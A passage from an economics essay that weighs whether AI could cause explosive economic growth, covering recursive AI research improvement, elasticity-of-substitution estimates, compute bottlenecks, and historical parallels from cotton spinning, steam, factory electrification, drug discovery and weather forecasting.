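| Return on capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Return on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The capability estimate relies on tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete with 50% reliability, based on the time a skilled person would need. That length has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli converts this trend into a share of research tasks by assuming a particular mathematical pattern for how many very long tasks research contains. If AI research depends on projects that take years more than Tadepalli assumes, capability may be rising more slowly than the estimate implies.

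An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations that draw each uncertain number at random. Efficiency is the tighter limit in 80% of the draws. An explosion never occurs when efficiency progress is in its slowest fifth, but occurs 85% of the time when it is in its fastest fifth. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so better measurements could substantially raise or lower the 49% figure.

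The 49% is a probability within the model, not a forecast of what AI companies will achieve. The model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training. If either of those is a serious bottleneck, the true probability is lower. The model also holds the number of chips fixed, and adding chips would speed up progress.

Tadepalli's result is compatible with the weaker loop that Cunningham and colleagues estimate, because a loop that is too weak to accelerate growth today could become strong enough later. Their 9% figure describes how useful AI has been to researchers recently, while Tadepalli considers where current trends would lead if they continued.

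#### From better AI to a richer economy

Explosive progress in AI research wouldn't necessarily cause explosive economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues separate the "narrow" abilities that improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that raise output elsewhere. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research needs only the narrow abilities. AI might therefore become superhuman at optimising code, where a computer can check each attempt in seconds, without becoming much better at managing a building site.

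Aghion and colleagues consider an AI that becomes superintelligent at all cognitive work. If physical tasks are essential, the direct effect on output may be modest, but the indirect effect could be much larger if the AI invents far better robots, materials and power sources. Output then explodes along with intelligence, unless physical limits stop those inventions from improving. The effect on the economy therefore depends on how much research speeds up when thinking gets faster but things must still be built and tested.

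### Is AI like earlier automation?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about growth to how seriously each side takes weak links. The main example is Jones and Tonetti, whose calibration, Coey argues, assumes that AI will resemble past automation. Coey wrote before their March draft, in response to the January figures, in which output is only 4% higher by 2040.

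The computer-industry simulation partly addresses this criticism by showing that the same model, with the same weak links, can produce growth of around 10% by 2040 if machines improve faster. But its pace is still based on an earlier technology. Computers took over one kind of task after another, and each kind needed its own software and equipment. An AI that can learn most jobs might take over many tasks at once.

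Bayesian Investor argues that this break has already happened, and that AI crossed an important threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned on one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because general-purpose robots would arrive around 2030 rather than in the 2040s or later.

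History supports Charles Jones's caution about how quickly AI will raise growth. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and American growth stayed close to 2% a year throughout. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles. Jones suggests that great inventions may have kept growth from slowing, in which case AI could be the latest invention to keep it at 2%. But these examples are weaker evidence about a technology that can do research itself, because people had to invent the applications of electricity.

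### What double-digit growth would require

Jones and Tonetti's equations can be used to compare each growth forecast with the past. When the split of income between capital and labour is stable, output per person grows at roughly the rate at which people improve, plus the automation rate (the rate at which the human share of tasks falls) divided by 1 − σ. If people improve by 0.5% a year and σ is 0.3, growth of 10% a year requires the human share of tasks to fall by 6.7% a year. The share would then halve about every 10 years, compared with every 41 years at the historical pace. Growth of 30% a year requires it to halve about every 3.4 years. If σ is 0.5, the halving times are about 15 years for 10% growth and 5 years for 30% growth.

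Fast growth also needs a lot of investment. In the model, the economy invests 20% of GDP, capital loses 5% of its value each year, and the capital stock is worth 2.5 years of GDP. If income per person grew by 10% a year and the population by 1%, the economy would have to invest 40% of GDP to keep that ratio. If income per person grew by 30%, it would have to invest 90%. To grow that fast with less investment, an economy would have to produce more with each dollar of capital. That might be possible if machines improve quickly or pay for themselves within months, but assets that are slow to build, such as power grids, could seriously limit growth.

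By these figures, 30% growth would require automation about 12 times as fast as in the past and a very different relationship between capital and output. The figures don't rule out such growth, so anyone who does needs a reason to think that AI and robots can't take over tasks that quickly.

### Which human tasks would matter?

The forecasts also depend on whether people will keep any tasks necessary for growth. With σ below 1, Jones and Tonetti's formula makes every task essential, so if people had to run every kindergarten forever, their work would eventually limit steel production too. Restrepo avoids this implication by distinguishing bottleneck work from supplementary work, since running kindergartens could be supplementary.

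As machines take over the bottleneck work in Restrepo's model, wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker. Labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing power grows, and computing power, rather than human labour, then limits how much bottleneck work the economy can do (Bara, 2025, *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*).

Bara accepts this framework but questions the assumption that machines need no more computing to do physical work than cognitive work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, are often harder for computers than logic and mathematics. In Bara's example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of cognitive work. With computing power growing by about 22% a year, machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical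 work after 92. If some essential physical task can never be automated, workers keep part of the economy's income forever.

The example is illustrative, and the 80-year delay depends heavily on how fast computing power grows. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips is growing 3.3-fold each year, a pace that would increase computing power ten-million-fold in about 13.5 years. Such growth may not last that long, and robots also need motors, hands and batteries, which don't get cheaper as quickly as chips. Still, a large gap in computing requirements would delay the automation of physical work for generations only if computing power grew far more slowly than it has recently.

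### How much growth would a bottleneck allow?

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu object that bottleneck arguments often cite physical limits or fixed inputs that would soon stop rapid growth, but don't calculate how much growth could happen first. They also doubt that governments could easily restrain growth, because doing so would generally require lasting global cooperation while countries and companies had strong reasons to use AI and training it kept getting cheaper.

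The formula for an input that becomes free gives a rough answer to the first complaint. Suppose land receives 5% of income, nobody can make more of it, and every other input becomes unlimited. If output grew by 30% a year, it would reach its limit of 20 times the initial level in about 11 years at σ = 1/2, and its limit of 3.6 times the initial level in about five years at σ = 0.3. Growth would actually slow before output reached either limit, so the fast period would be shorter than these figures and the slowdown more gradual than a sudden stop.

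A fixed input can therefore rule out infinite output and still allow years of growth at rates no large economy has had. Sceptics who expect growth to stay near 2% must also claim that the scarce inputs already receive a large share of income, that σ is very low, or that machines will take a long time to spread through the rest of the economy.

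## How strong are the bottlenecks in real data?

Most recent estimates of σ between machines and workers lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Where σ falls in that range barely affects the forecast for small improvements, but largely determines it for very large ones. In the table below, cognitive work receives a third of income, as in the earlier example, and the amount of cognitive work increases while everything else stays the same.

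| Amount of cognitive work | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more | +3.0% | +3.1% | +3.2% |
| Double | +14% | +20% | +23% |
| 100 times | +19% | +49% | +120% |
| Unlimited | +19% | +50% | +158% |

The table also shows why σ is hard to measure. Most changes in a real economy are closer to 10% than to a hundredfold, and after a 10% change output is almost the same whatever σ is. Economists therefore usually estimate σ from what firms buy rather than from how much the economy produces.

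### Machines and workers

The usual method for estimating σ compares changes in prices with changes in quantities. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker, σ between machines and workers is 0.5. The method needs a price change unrelated to technology, which is hard to find. If better robots arrive while wages are rising, firms buy more machines for both reasons, and the estimate is too high.

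Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, which would make bottlenecks very mild. After correcting for three problems, they got a mean of 0.3. The first is publication bias. A researcher who gets an impossible result, such as a negative elasticity, will probably discard it, but may keep a result that is too high by as much. The second is that some studies compare countries, which differ in much more than wages and machine prices. The third is that many studies omit the equation for how much capital firms choose to use. The corrections are large, so the 0.3 figure depends heavily on which methods one trusts.

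Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, built their estimate of σ up from individual factories. Suppose one factory uses many machines and another uses mostly workers. When wages rise, both may buy a few more machines, but the second factory's costs rise more, so it loses customers to the first. That shift raises machines per worker across manufacturing by more than the changes inside the factories would alone. Counting both effects, they estimated that σ for American manufacturing was 0.5 to 0.7 and had fallen slightly since 1970. Their 2014 version gave about 0.7 and found substantially higher values in less-developed countries. A 2025 study by Young, which Jones and Tonetti cite, found 0.4 to 0.5 for the United States.

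### Why σ between tasks should be lower

These estimates measure how easily machines replace workers, while the bottleneck models depend on how easily one task replaces another. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between machines and workers is an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks, σ. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines. If machines keep doing the same tasks, firms use 3% more machine work per worker, which is the response at σ = 0.3. But higher wages also make it worthwhile to automate a few more tasks, which might add another 2%. An economist who sees only the total of 5% will report an elasticity of 0.5, although σ is 0.3.

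The argument shows that σ between tasks is lower than the published estimates, but not how much lower. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used σ = 0.5 and put the median of typical estimates for capital and labour at around 0.5. In March they used 0.3 and cited the corrected mean of Gechert and colleagues. If that mean is right and is an upper bound, σ between tasks should be below 0.3. It could still be 0.5 if Oberfield and Raval are right.

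### Research teams

Benjamin Jones's model of research uses σ = 1/2 in most examples. The main evidence for that value comes from Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019), who compared the citations that teams of scientists and inventors received with the members' individual records.

Suppose one scientist's work typically gets 10 citations and another's gets 40. If a strong partner can fully make up for a weak one, the pair should do as well as two scientists who each get 25, the average. If the weaker partner determines the result, they should only match two who each get 10. At σ = 1/2, they should match two who each get 16, the harmonic mean of 10 and 40. Ahmadpoor and Jones made this kind of comparison in hundreds of fields, and their median estimate was close to σ = 1/2.

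This is evidence that research has weak links, but it measures how people's abilities combine rather than how tasks do. Co-authors often share tasks, so a strong scientist can repair a weak colleague's analysis. A machine that only analyses data can't repair a badly run experiment, so σ between tasks could be lower than σ between colleagues. The evidence could also overstate bottlenecks. If leading scientists save their best ideas for their best collaborators, mixed teams will do badly even without bottlenecks.

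### Researchers and computing power

The two main inputs to AI research are researchers' thinking and the computing power that runs their experiments. AI could soon supply far more thinking, while chips take longer to build. Better thinking can replace some experiments, but researchers can't know whether a method works on a large model until someone tries it.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show how σ affects whether progress explodes if AI can do everything a human researcher does but computing power stays fixed. If σ is above 1 and researchers don't duplicate one another's work, progress explodes as long as β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is below 1. If σ is below 1, fixed computing power caps research effort, so progress explodes only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider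 that fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

The estimate of σ uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives σ = 2.58, which makes researchers and computing power strong substitutes. At that value, a tenfold fall in the relative price of computing would lead a company to use about 380 times as much of it per researcher.

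Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate, counting experiments nearly as large as AI companies' best models instead of raw computing. Companies may learn most from experiments of this size. The best models have grown so much that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing got cheaper. With this measure, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

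Random error can't explain the difference. Whitfill and Wu report two standard errors for each estimate, and even with the larger one, the 95% range stays above 1.2 for raw computing and below 0.8 for experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable, however. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and some of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The weakest data are for research computing. Whitfill and Wu had one press report, which put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing at a third of its spending on training, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year.

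This weakens the estimate of −0.10 the most. If research computing is always a third of training computing, every company can run the same number of full-size experiments every year. When the number of experiments never changes, it is very hard to learn from the data how companies substitute between experiments and researchers. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

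The same assumption undermines a test they offer that seems to favour counting experiments. They argue that if raw computing were the right measure, adding the amount of training computing to the calculation shouldn't change σ, but it changes σ completely. However, they calculated research computing from training computing, so the two move together whichever measure is right.

The bottleneck also depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the models. If a researcher can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu allow for such savings but assume they stay constant. If AI researchers are much better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, they could loosen the bottleneck even with σ near zero.

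### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti also look for bottlenecks in the history of American growth. They estimate how much growth the economy would have lost if the machines of 1950 had improved but taken on no new tasks. If bottlenecks are strong, productivity would have risen only a little in that case.

They start with official statistics for private business, where TFP grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Using the income shares of labour and capital and a value for σ, they split this growth into changes in the effectiveness of workers and of capital. Workers became 2.3% more effective each year, while capital became 1.0% less effective. Capital can become less effective in this sense even as machines improve, because when machines take over more tasks, each unit of capital has to cover more of them, while workers can concentrate on fewer. Young had already found the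 same decline with different data.

The rest of the calculation has four steps:

1. The human share of tasks fell by 1.7% a year. At σ = 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks made them about 2.4% more effective each year (1.7 ÷ 0.7).
2. Workers became only 2.3% more effective in total. This leaves about −0.1% a year for people getting better at individual tasks and for every other source of growth.
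3. Nearly all TFP growth must therefore have come from machines getting better at tasks they had already taken over. Capital received 35% of income on average, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.
4. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023 instead of rising to 42%. The rapid improvement of machines would have affected a smaller and smaller part of the economy, and 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared.

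In this calculation, replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing by itself, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes as the machine keeps improving afterwards, so the share of growth that economists credit to automation depends on how long they follow each machine after the switch. If automation is frozen in 1987 instead of 1950, the loss by 2017 is 57% of TFP growth in car manufacturing, 50% in retail and 20% in the computer industry. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, puts automation's contribution to past growth at "around half".

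The results for private business also change a great deal with the assumptions:

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth from people and other sources (at most) | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Machines' yearly lead over people (at least) | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
| TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 (at least) | 57% | 87% | 134% | not given |

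A loss of 134% means productivity would have fallen. At σ = 0.75, which the January draft also tried, people and all other sources of growth would have had to get worse by at least 4.3% a year for 73 years. That is hard to believe, so the exercise favors a low σ. If people and other sources didn't get worse on average, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that σ is at most about 0.26. But if automation was only half as fast as they estimate, the limit rises to about 0.63, high enough to include most published estimates.

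#### Asking ChatGPT about 1957

The automation rate is the weakest number in the calculation, and Jones and Tonetti call it a "heroic measurement". They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which searches the web and writes reports, to list tasks that each industry has needed throughout the period. The tool then estimated what percentage of each task machines did in years such as 1957 and 1967. The automated share is the plain average over all the tasks. They had considered hiring research assistants to search the historical literature instead. In their January slides, they mention Google's Gemini as a check on the results.

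A plain average depends on how finely the list divides the work. If "painting the car" is split into five tasks, an early success of automation counts five times. The instructions also contain at least one mistake. The car manufacturing version tells ChatGPT to consider "the fraction of farms" that had automated each task, presumably a leftover from the agriculture version.

Halving the automation rate means that machines did about 64% of tasks in 2023 instead of 81%, starting from 33% in 1950. An error of that size is quite possible because nobody kept records of the tasks. Yet it cuts machines' lead over people from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti leave the corresponding figure for lost growth blank, but their formula would put the minimum loss at only about 3% of TFP growth. In the January draft, with σ at 0.5, halving the rate reduced the loss from 134% to 45%. The result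 that freezing automation would have removed most of the growth therefore holds only if ChatGPT's estimates are roughly right.

Jones and Tonetti make two other assumptions that matter less. The first is that newly automated tasks used at least as much labour as the average remaining task. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, since people are slow at many things that machines do easily. The second is that people and machines would have improved at the same rates without further automation. But inventors who couldn't automate new tasks would probably have put more effort into helping people do them, so the economy would have lost less growth than the calculation suggests.

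### Do small changes predict large ones?

The estimates for machines and workers come mostly from modest price changes, but forecasts about AI apply them to inputs that become hundreds or millions of times more plentiful. Computing is one of the few inputs that have already become that much more plentiful. Jones and Tonetti take the fall in computers' share of American business income, from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, as evidence that σ is below 1.

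The size of the fall also helps in estimating σ. In the CES formula, if computers keep doing the same tasks, the ratio of spending on computers to all other spending is proportional to the relative price of computing raised to the power 1 − σ. Suppose this price has fallen 100-fold since 2000. At σ = 0.3, computers' share of income would have dropped from 4.3% to less than 0.2%. For the share to fall only to 3.0%, σ would have to be about 0.92, or about 0.95 if the price had fallen 1,000-fold.

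Jones and Tonetti's model can explain this without a high σ, because computers also took over new tasks, which kept their share of income up. We can't tell from the income share alone whether σ is low and automation fast, or σ is high and automation limited. But the economy's total response to cheap computing over two decades was much more flexible than σ = 0.3 would suggest. If it responded to cheap cognitive work in the same way, with an overall elasticity of 0.92, 100 times as much cognitive work would raise output almost fourfold, compared with 19% at an elasticity of 0.3.

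There are good reasons to expect more flexibility over long periods. Coey argues that firms have a strong incentive to aim their research at whatever limits production, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model new ideas improve all tasks together. Coey also doubts that people and machines are simply rivals for each task. If people use AI to do bottleneck tasks better, those tasks can speed up long before machines take them over.

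Customers can also change what they buy. *Comment on Barnett 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models an economy that needs both accounting and bricklaying, each of which combines remote work with work that people can't do remotely. The elasticity for the whole economy then differs from the elasticity within either trade. If remote work becomes cheap, accounting gets cheaper relative to bricklaying, and people can buy more of it even if neither trade changes its methods. Oberfield and Raval found the same effect between factories.

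Countries differ in technology, which is a good reason to distrust comparisons between them. But differences between countries usually build up over decades, so these comparisons may capture slow adjustments that yearly data miss. In removing the bias, Gechert and colleagues' correction may also discard evidence useful for estimating a long-run elasticity.

On the other hand, σ could fall as an input becomes extremely plentiful. The CES formula keeps σ constant, but firms presumably make the easiest replacements first. A factory might replace half of its inspectors with cameras at little cost, then find that the rest deal with faults no camera can recognise. Data from the first half of that process would overstate how easy the remaining inspectors are to replace.

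A low σ is therefore most credible for the first few years after an input becomes cheap, when firms still have their old equipment, staff and product designs. Over several decades, how quickly machines take over new tasks matters at least as much as σ, and economists have measured it even less well.

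## What happened when one step became far cheaper in the past?

In the 1780s and 1790s, the cost of spinning the yarn for a standard piece of British cotton cloth fell by about three quarters, but the price of the cloth fell by only 37%. Weaving had become the bottleneck, and power looms didn't weave most of the country's cotton until about 1832. The histories of cotton, steam, electric motors, drug research and scientific computing give more direct evidence about such long adjustments than estimates of σ do, because in each case one step improved greatly and the others had decades to catch up.

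### Cotton

A spinner at a hand wheel made about eight hanks (6,720 yards) of yarn a day. The spinning jenny, which James Hargreaves invented in the mid-1760s, let one person work 16 spindles. Each spindle ran much more slowly than the wheel, so output rose only about threefold, to 26 hanks. In *After the great inventions*, Maw, Solar and colleagues (2022) find that later improvements to the machines mattered more than their invention. Output per worker, counting the people who prepared the cotton, rose from about 94 pounds of yarn a year by hand to 187 with an early jenny, 894 in 1817 and 2,919 in 1850.

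Cotton firms' accounts show how this affected the price of cloth. The figures below, from Harley's *Prices and Profits in Cotton Textiles during the Industrial Revolution*, are in shillings per piece of printing cloth, adjusted for inflation.

| | 1782–85 | 1796–1800 | 1826–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cotton | 11.4 | 11.8 | 2.8 |
| Spinning | 31.5 | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| Weaving | 6.1 | 10.9 | 4.5 |
| Price of the cloth | 49.0 | 30.9 | 9.8 |

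Spinning fell from 64% of the cloth's price to 27% by 1800, while weaving rose from 12% to 35%. If raw cotton and weaving had stayed at their old prices, the cloth would have cost 25.7 shillings. But weaving became 4.8 shillings more expensive, which offset about a fifth of the savings from spinning. The figures include profits as well as costs, so some of the early fall in the price of spinning probably came from new competitors after Richard Arkwright lost the patent on his spinning machine.

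Weaving became more expensive because the looms hadn't changed and the mills needed many more weavers. The number of weavers rose from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, according to Allen's *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2017). From 1793 to 1817 they earned on average 93% more than they would have if their pay had kept its earlier ratio to building labourers' pay. Labour moved into weaving on a huge scale, but the gains didn't go to the people the machines had replaced. Many women lost the income they had earned by spinning in their cottages, while the new weaving jobs went mostly to men.

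High pay also attracted inventors. Edmund Cartwright began work on a power loom after a conversation in 1784 and spent about £30,000 without producing one that made money. William Horrocks's loom of 1802 was the first to succeed commercially. It averaged only 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, while a good hand weaver averaged 65, but it ran for longer hours and was operated by women on lower wages. Allen calculates that, with a new machine for preparing the yarn, a power loom needed 33 passes a minute to compete with hand weavers at their high wages. At the weavers' old relative pay, it would have needed about 70, which looms reached only around 1820. Allen concludes that without the weavers' boom the power loom might never have been invented.

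That conclusion rests on a cost model, but Ireland provides a partial check. Power looms needed only minor changes to weave linen, yet Irish firms still wove it by hand in the 1840s, when wages were very low. The firms began to install power looms after the Famine reduced the number of workers and wages rose.

Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, argues that firms work on a particular problem because an imbalance between connected steps, which he calls a "focusing device", makes it obvious. The wish to save money can't explain the choice, because firms always want to cut costs of every kind. The flying shuttle sped up weaving and left weavers short of yarn; spinning machines then left the industry short of weavers. Around 1900, a new steel let tools cut metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute instead of about 20, but existing machines couldn't withstand the strain, so engineers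 redesigned almost every other part of them.

Rosenberg's and Allen's accounts are compatible in the case of cotton, because the imbalance raised weavers' pay. They differ when a bottleneck doesn't raise any price or wage. An engineer can see that a machine shakes itself apart, but nobody earns more when a project waits a year for a permit. On Allen's account, bottlenecks that don't raise prices or wages should attract much less invention.

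Cotton output grew enormously. According to Allen (2009), in *Cotton*, England spun about 3 million pounds of yarn a year in the mid-eighteenth century, and by the 1830s the industry employed 425,000 people and produced 8% of British GDP. By 1850 the country was spinning roughly 540 million pounds a year. Hulten's rule, applied to cotton's tiny share of spending in 1760, would have missed nearly all of this growth. Spinning and weaving were strict complements, since a given cloth needs a given amount of yarn, but English cotton cloth was a good substitute for wool, linen and Indian cotton. When English cloth became cheap, buyers at home and abroad switched to it, and cotton's share of the economy rose.

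Even so, Harley argues that the cotton industry was too small and too weakly linked to other industries to raise national growth much during the Industrial Revolution. Some of its growth also replaced other producers' output. Bengal had been making about 85 million pounds of yarn a year when England made 3 million.

### Steam

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimates how much steam engines and railways then added to the growth of output per worker in Britain:

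| Period | Added growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02% |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20% |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38% |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21% |

Steam power's largest effect came about 80 years after Watt's engine, and railways accounted for roughly two thirds of it. Steam power didn't become much cheaper in the early decades, though economists often cite the delay as a warning about AI. One horsepower cost £33.50 a year with the engines of 1760 and £20.40 in both 1800 and 1830, then fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910. Water wheels remained a cheap alternative for a long time, and in 1830 they supplied as much power as steam did.

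The early limits were mostly in the engine itself. Watt couldn't get a cylinder of accurate enough width until John Wilkinson built a new boring mill. High-pressure engines used far less coal, but they needed stronger boilers, which became economical for textile mills only in the 1840s. So the 80 years were largely the time it took to make steam cheap, and they are weaker evidence of how the economy responds once an input is already cheap.

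Crafts's method resembles Hulten's rule. Between 1870 and 1910, the real annual cost of a horsepower fell by £3.90. Multiplying that by the 9.7 million horsepower in use at the end of the period gives a saving of 1.8% of GDP, or about 0.05% a year over the 40 years. The method leaves out inventions that cheap power made possible elsewhere. There were probably few of these before 1850, since inventors had developed the main textile machines for other kinds of power, but they may have been important later.

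Crafts also finds that information technology had a much larger effect than steam ever did. It added 0.68% a year to growth in output per worker in American business between 1974 and 1990, when computers were improving far faster than steam engines had. An input that quickly becomes very cheap can therefore raise growth sooner, although 0.68% a year is far from explosive growth.

### Electric motors

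Electric motors were driving factory machines by about 1883. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* gives their share of power in American manufacturing in 1900 as under 5%, while Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* gives it as 10%. The share had passed 50% by 1919 and reached nearly 80% in 1929.

Total output followed a similar path. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

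The bottleneck was the design of the factory. In a steam-powered plant, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. At first, many owners only replaced the engine with electric motors that each turned a section of shaft. This saved some energy but left the layout as it was. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy shafts or walls strong enough to hold them. They could spread out on a single floor, with machines arranged in the order of the work, and could change one department without stopping the rest. These changes let factories produce more with the same labour and capital, which Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, considers more important than the saving in energy.

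Owners had a good reason to wait. Suppose an old plant costs $80 per unit to run, while a new electric plant would cost $60 per unit to run plus $30 for the building. The owner keeps the old plant because its building is already paid for. Once that building wears out, rebuilding the old kind of plant would bring its cost to $110, so the electric plant is cheaper at $90. If electricity had cut the running cost to $40, the new plant would have cost $70 in total, and replacing the old one at once would have paid. Such delays therefore depend on how large the new technology's advantage is.

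The economist Paul David made the case famous in 1990 by comparing electric motors with computers. Computers were spreading quickly while measured productivity grew slowly, and David argued in *Computer and Dynamo* that the history of electrification could help economists understand why. Computers did boost American productivity a few years later, in the second half of the 1990s.

More recent research casts doubt on part of David's account. *Powering Up Productivity*, by Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, compares American counties near early hydroelectric plants with those farther away, and industries that used a lot of energy with those that used little, from 1890 to 1940. Output per worker rose quickly after electricity arrived and stayed higher, and organisation also changed quickly. Using data on individual manufacturers in North Carolina, Damron finds that those who electrified raised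 their productivity relative to those who didn't.

Both accounts can be right if factories gained soon after they electrified but most of them electrified late. In that case, the delay came from getting cheap power from regional grids and replacing old plants, not from learning to use the motors. Electricity also doesn't explain all the gains of the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than ten years before. David and Wright think this led firms to choose and use their workers better while they rebuilt their factories.

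### DNA sequencing and drug discovery

Reading a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. The cost fell around 180,000-fold, far faster than any cost in cotton, steam or electricity. Over roughly the same period, the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved each year only doubled, from about 25 in the 2000s to about 50 around 2020.

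Drug approvals are a crude measure of the effects of cheap sequencing, because it also led to services that hardly existed before. Doctors can now check a fetus for some genetic disorders with a sample of the mother's blood, choose cancer drugs by the mutations in a tumour, and follow new variants of a virus as they spread. As with cotton, spending on sequencing in 2001 would have been a poor guide to these uses. But for most diseases, researchers still have to work out what a genetic difference does, find a treatment that acts on it and test the treatment in people.

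Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took most of a year to develop, even though sequencing and design were nearly instant. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, after about 11 months. Making the design step instant would have saved less than 1% of that time. Eleven months was still very fast for a vaccine, because companies overlapped stages that they normally do in sequence and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The speed-up came from money and effort spent on the slow steps, though it also depended on earlier years of research on similar viruses.

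*Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues, 2012) found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of roughly 80-fold. Yet over the same decades, the number of drug-like molecules that one chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold, and the cost of testing a collection of molecules against a protein fell about tenfold after the mid-1990s. The paper calls the decline in efficiency "Eroom's law", which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

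Drugs did not become much cheaper to discover, as they should have if chemistry and screening had been the bottleneck. Scannell and colleagues give several reasons. A new drug has to improve on all the good drugs that already exist, many of which are now cheap generics. Regulators ask for more evidence after each safety scandal. Companies also came to rely on testing huge numbers of molecules against a single protein, which may be a poor predictor of what happens in a patient.

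*When Quality Beats Quantity*, a later paper by Scannell and Jim Bosley (2016), made the last reason precise. It modelled drug discovery as a series of tests whose results correlate more or less closely with a drug's real effect in people. Raising that correlation by 0.1 could help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many molecules. For example, suppose a company tests 1,000 molecules and picks the one with the best score, and the scores have a correlation of 0.4 with the real effect. If both follow a bell curve, the chosen molecule will on average be 1.30 standard deviations better than a typical one. Testing 10,000 molecules raises this to 1.54, but raising the correlation to 0.5 with the original 1,000 gives 1.62.

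Drug companies had plenty of molecules but couldn't tell which ones were good, so making more of them added little. This is a different kind of bottleneck from the shortage of weavers, when mills had plenty of good yarn and needed more workers to weave it.

Without the cheaper tools, the decline might have been even steeper. It also didn't last. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) found that new drugs per dollar had been rising since about 2010. The paper attributed much of the rise to better information about the causes of disease, including human genetics. Cheap sequencing may therefore have helped, after a delay of about a decade, by improving the choice of what to test. A shift toward rare diseases, where trials are smaller, also contributed.

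### Scientific computing

Scientific computing is the closest historical parallel to automated mathematics, because machines took over an entire kind of mathematical work. Before the Second World War, "computer" was a job title for a person who did calculations. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), William Nordhaus estimated that machines had become 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion times as good at calculation as people working by hand, depending on the measure.

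Weather forecasting needed fast calculation more than almost any other field. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson spent weeks calculating a six-hour forecast by hand and published the result in 1922. In 1950, the early electronic computer ENIAC took about 24 hours to produce a 24-hour forecast. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, found that the range of useful forecasts had been extending by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast became as good as a five-day one had been ten years earlier. Supercomputers usually became at least 100 times as fast each decade.

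Accurate weather forecasts required more than fast calculation. Richardson's forecast predicted a huge change in air pressure on a day when the pressure hardly moved, mainly because the starting measurements of wind and pressure didn't fit together. Better forecasts needed satellites, better ways to combine their data and a better understanding of clouds and oceans. Small errors in the starting data also grow quickly, which limits how far ahead even the fastest computer can forecast.

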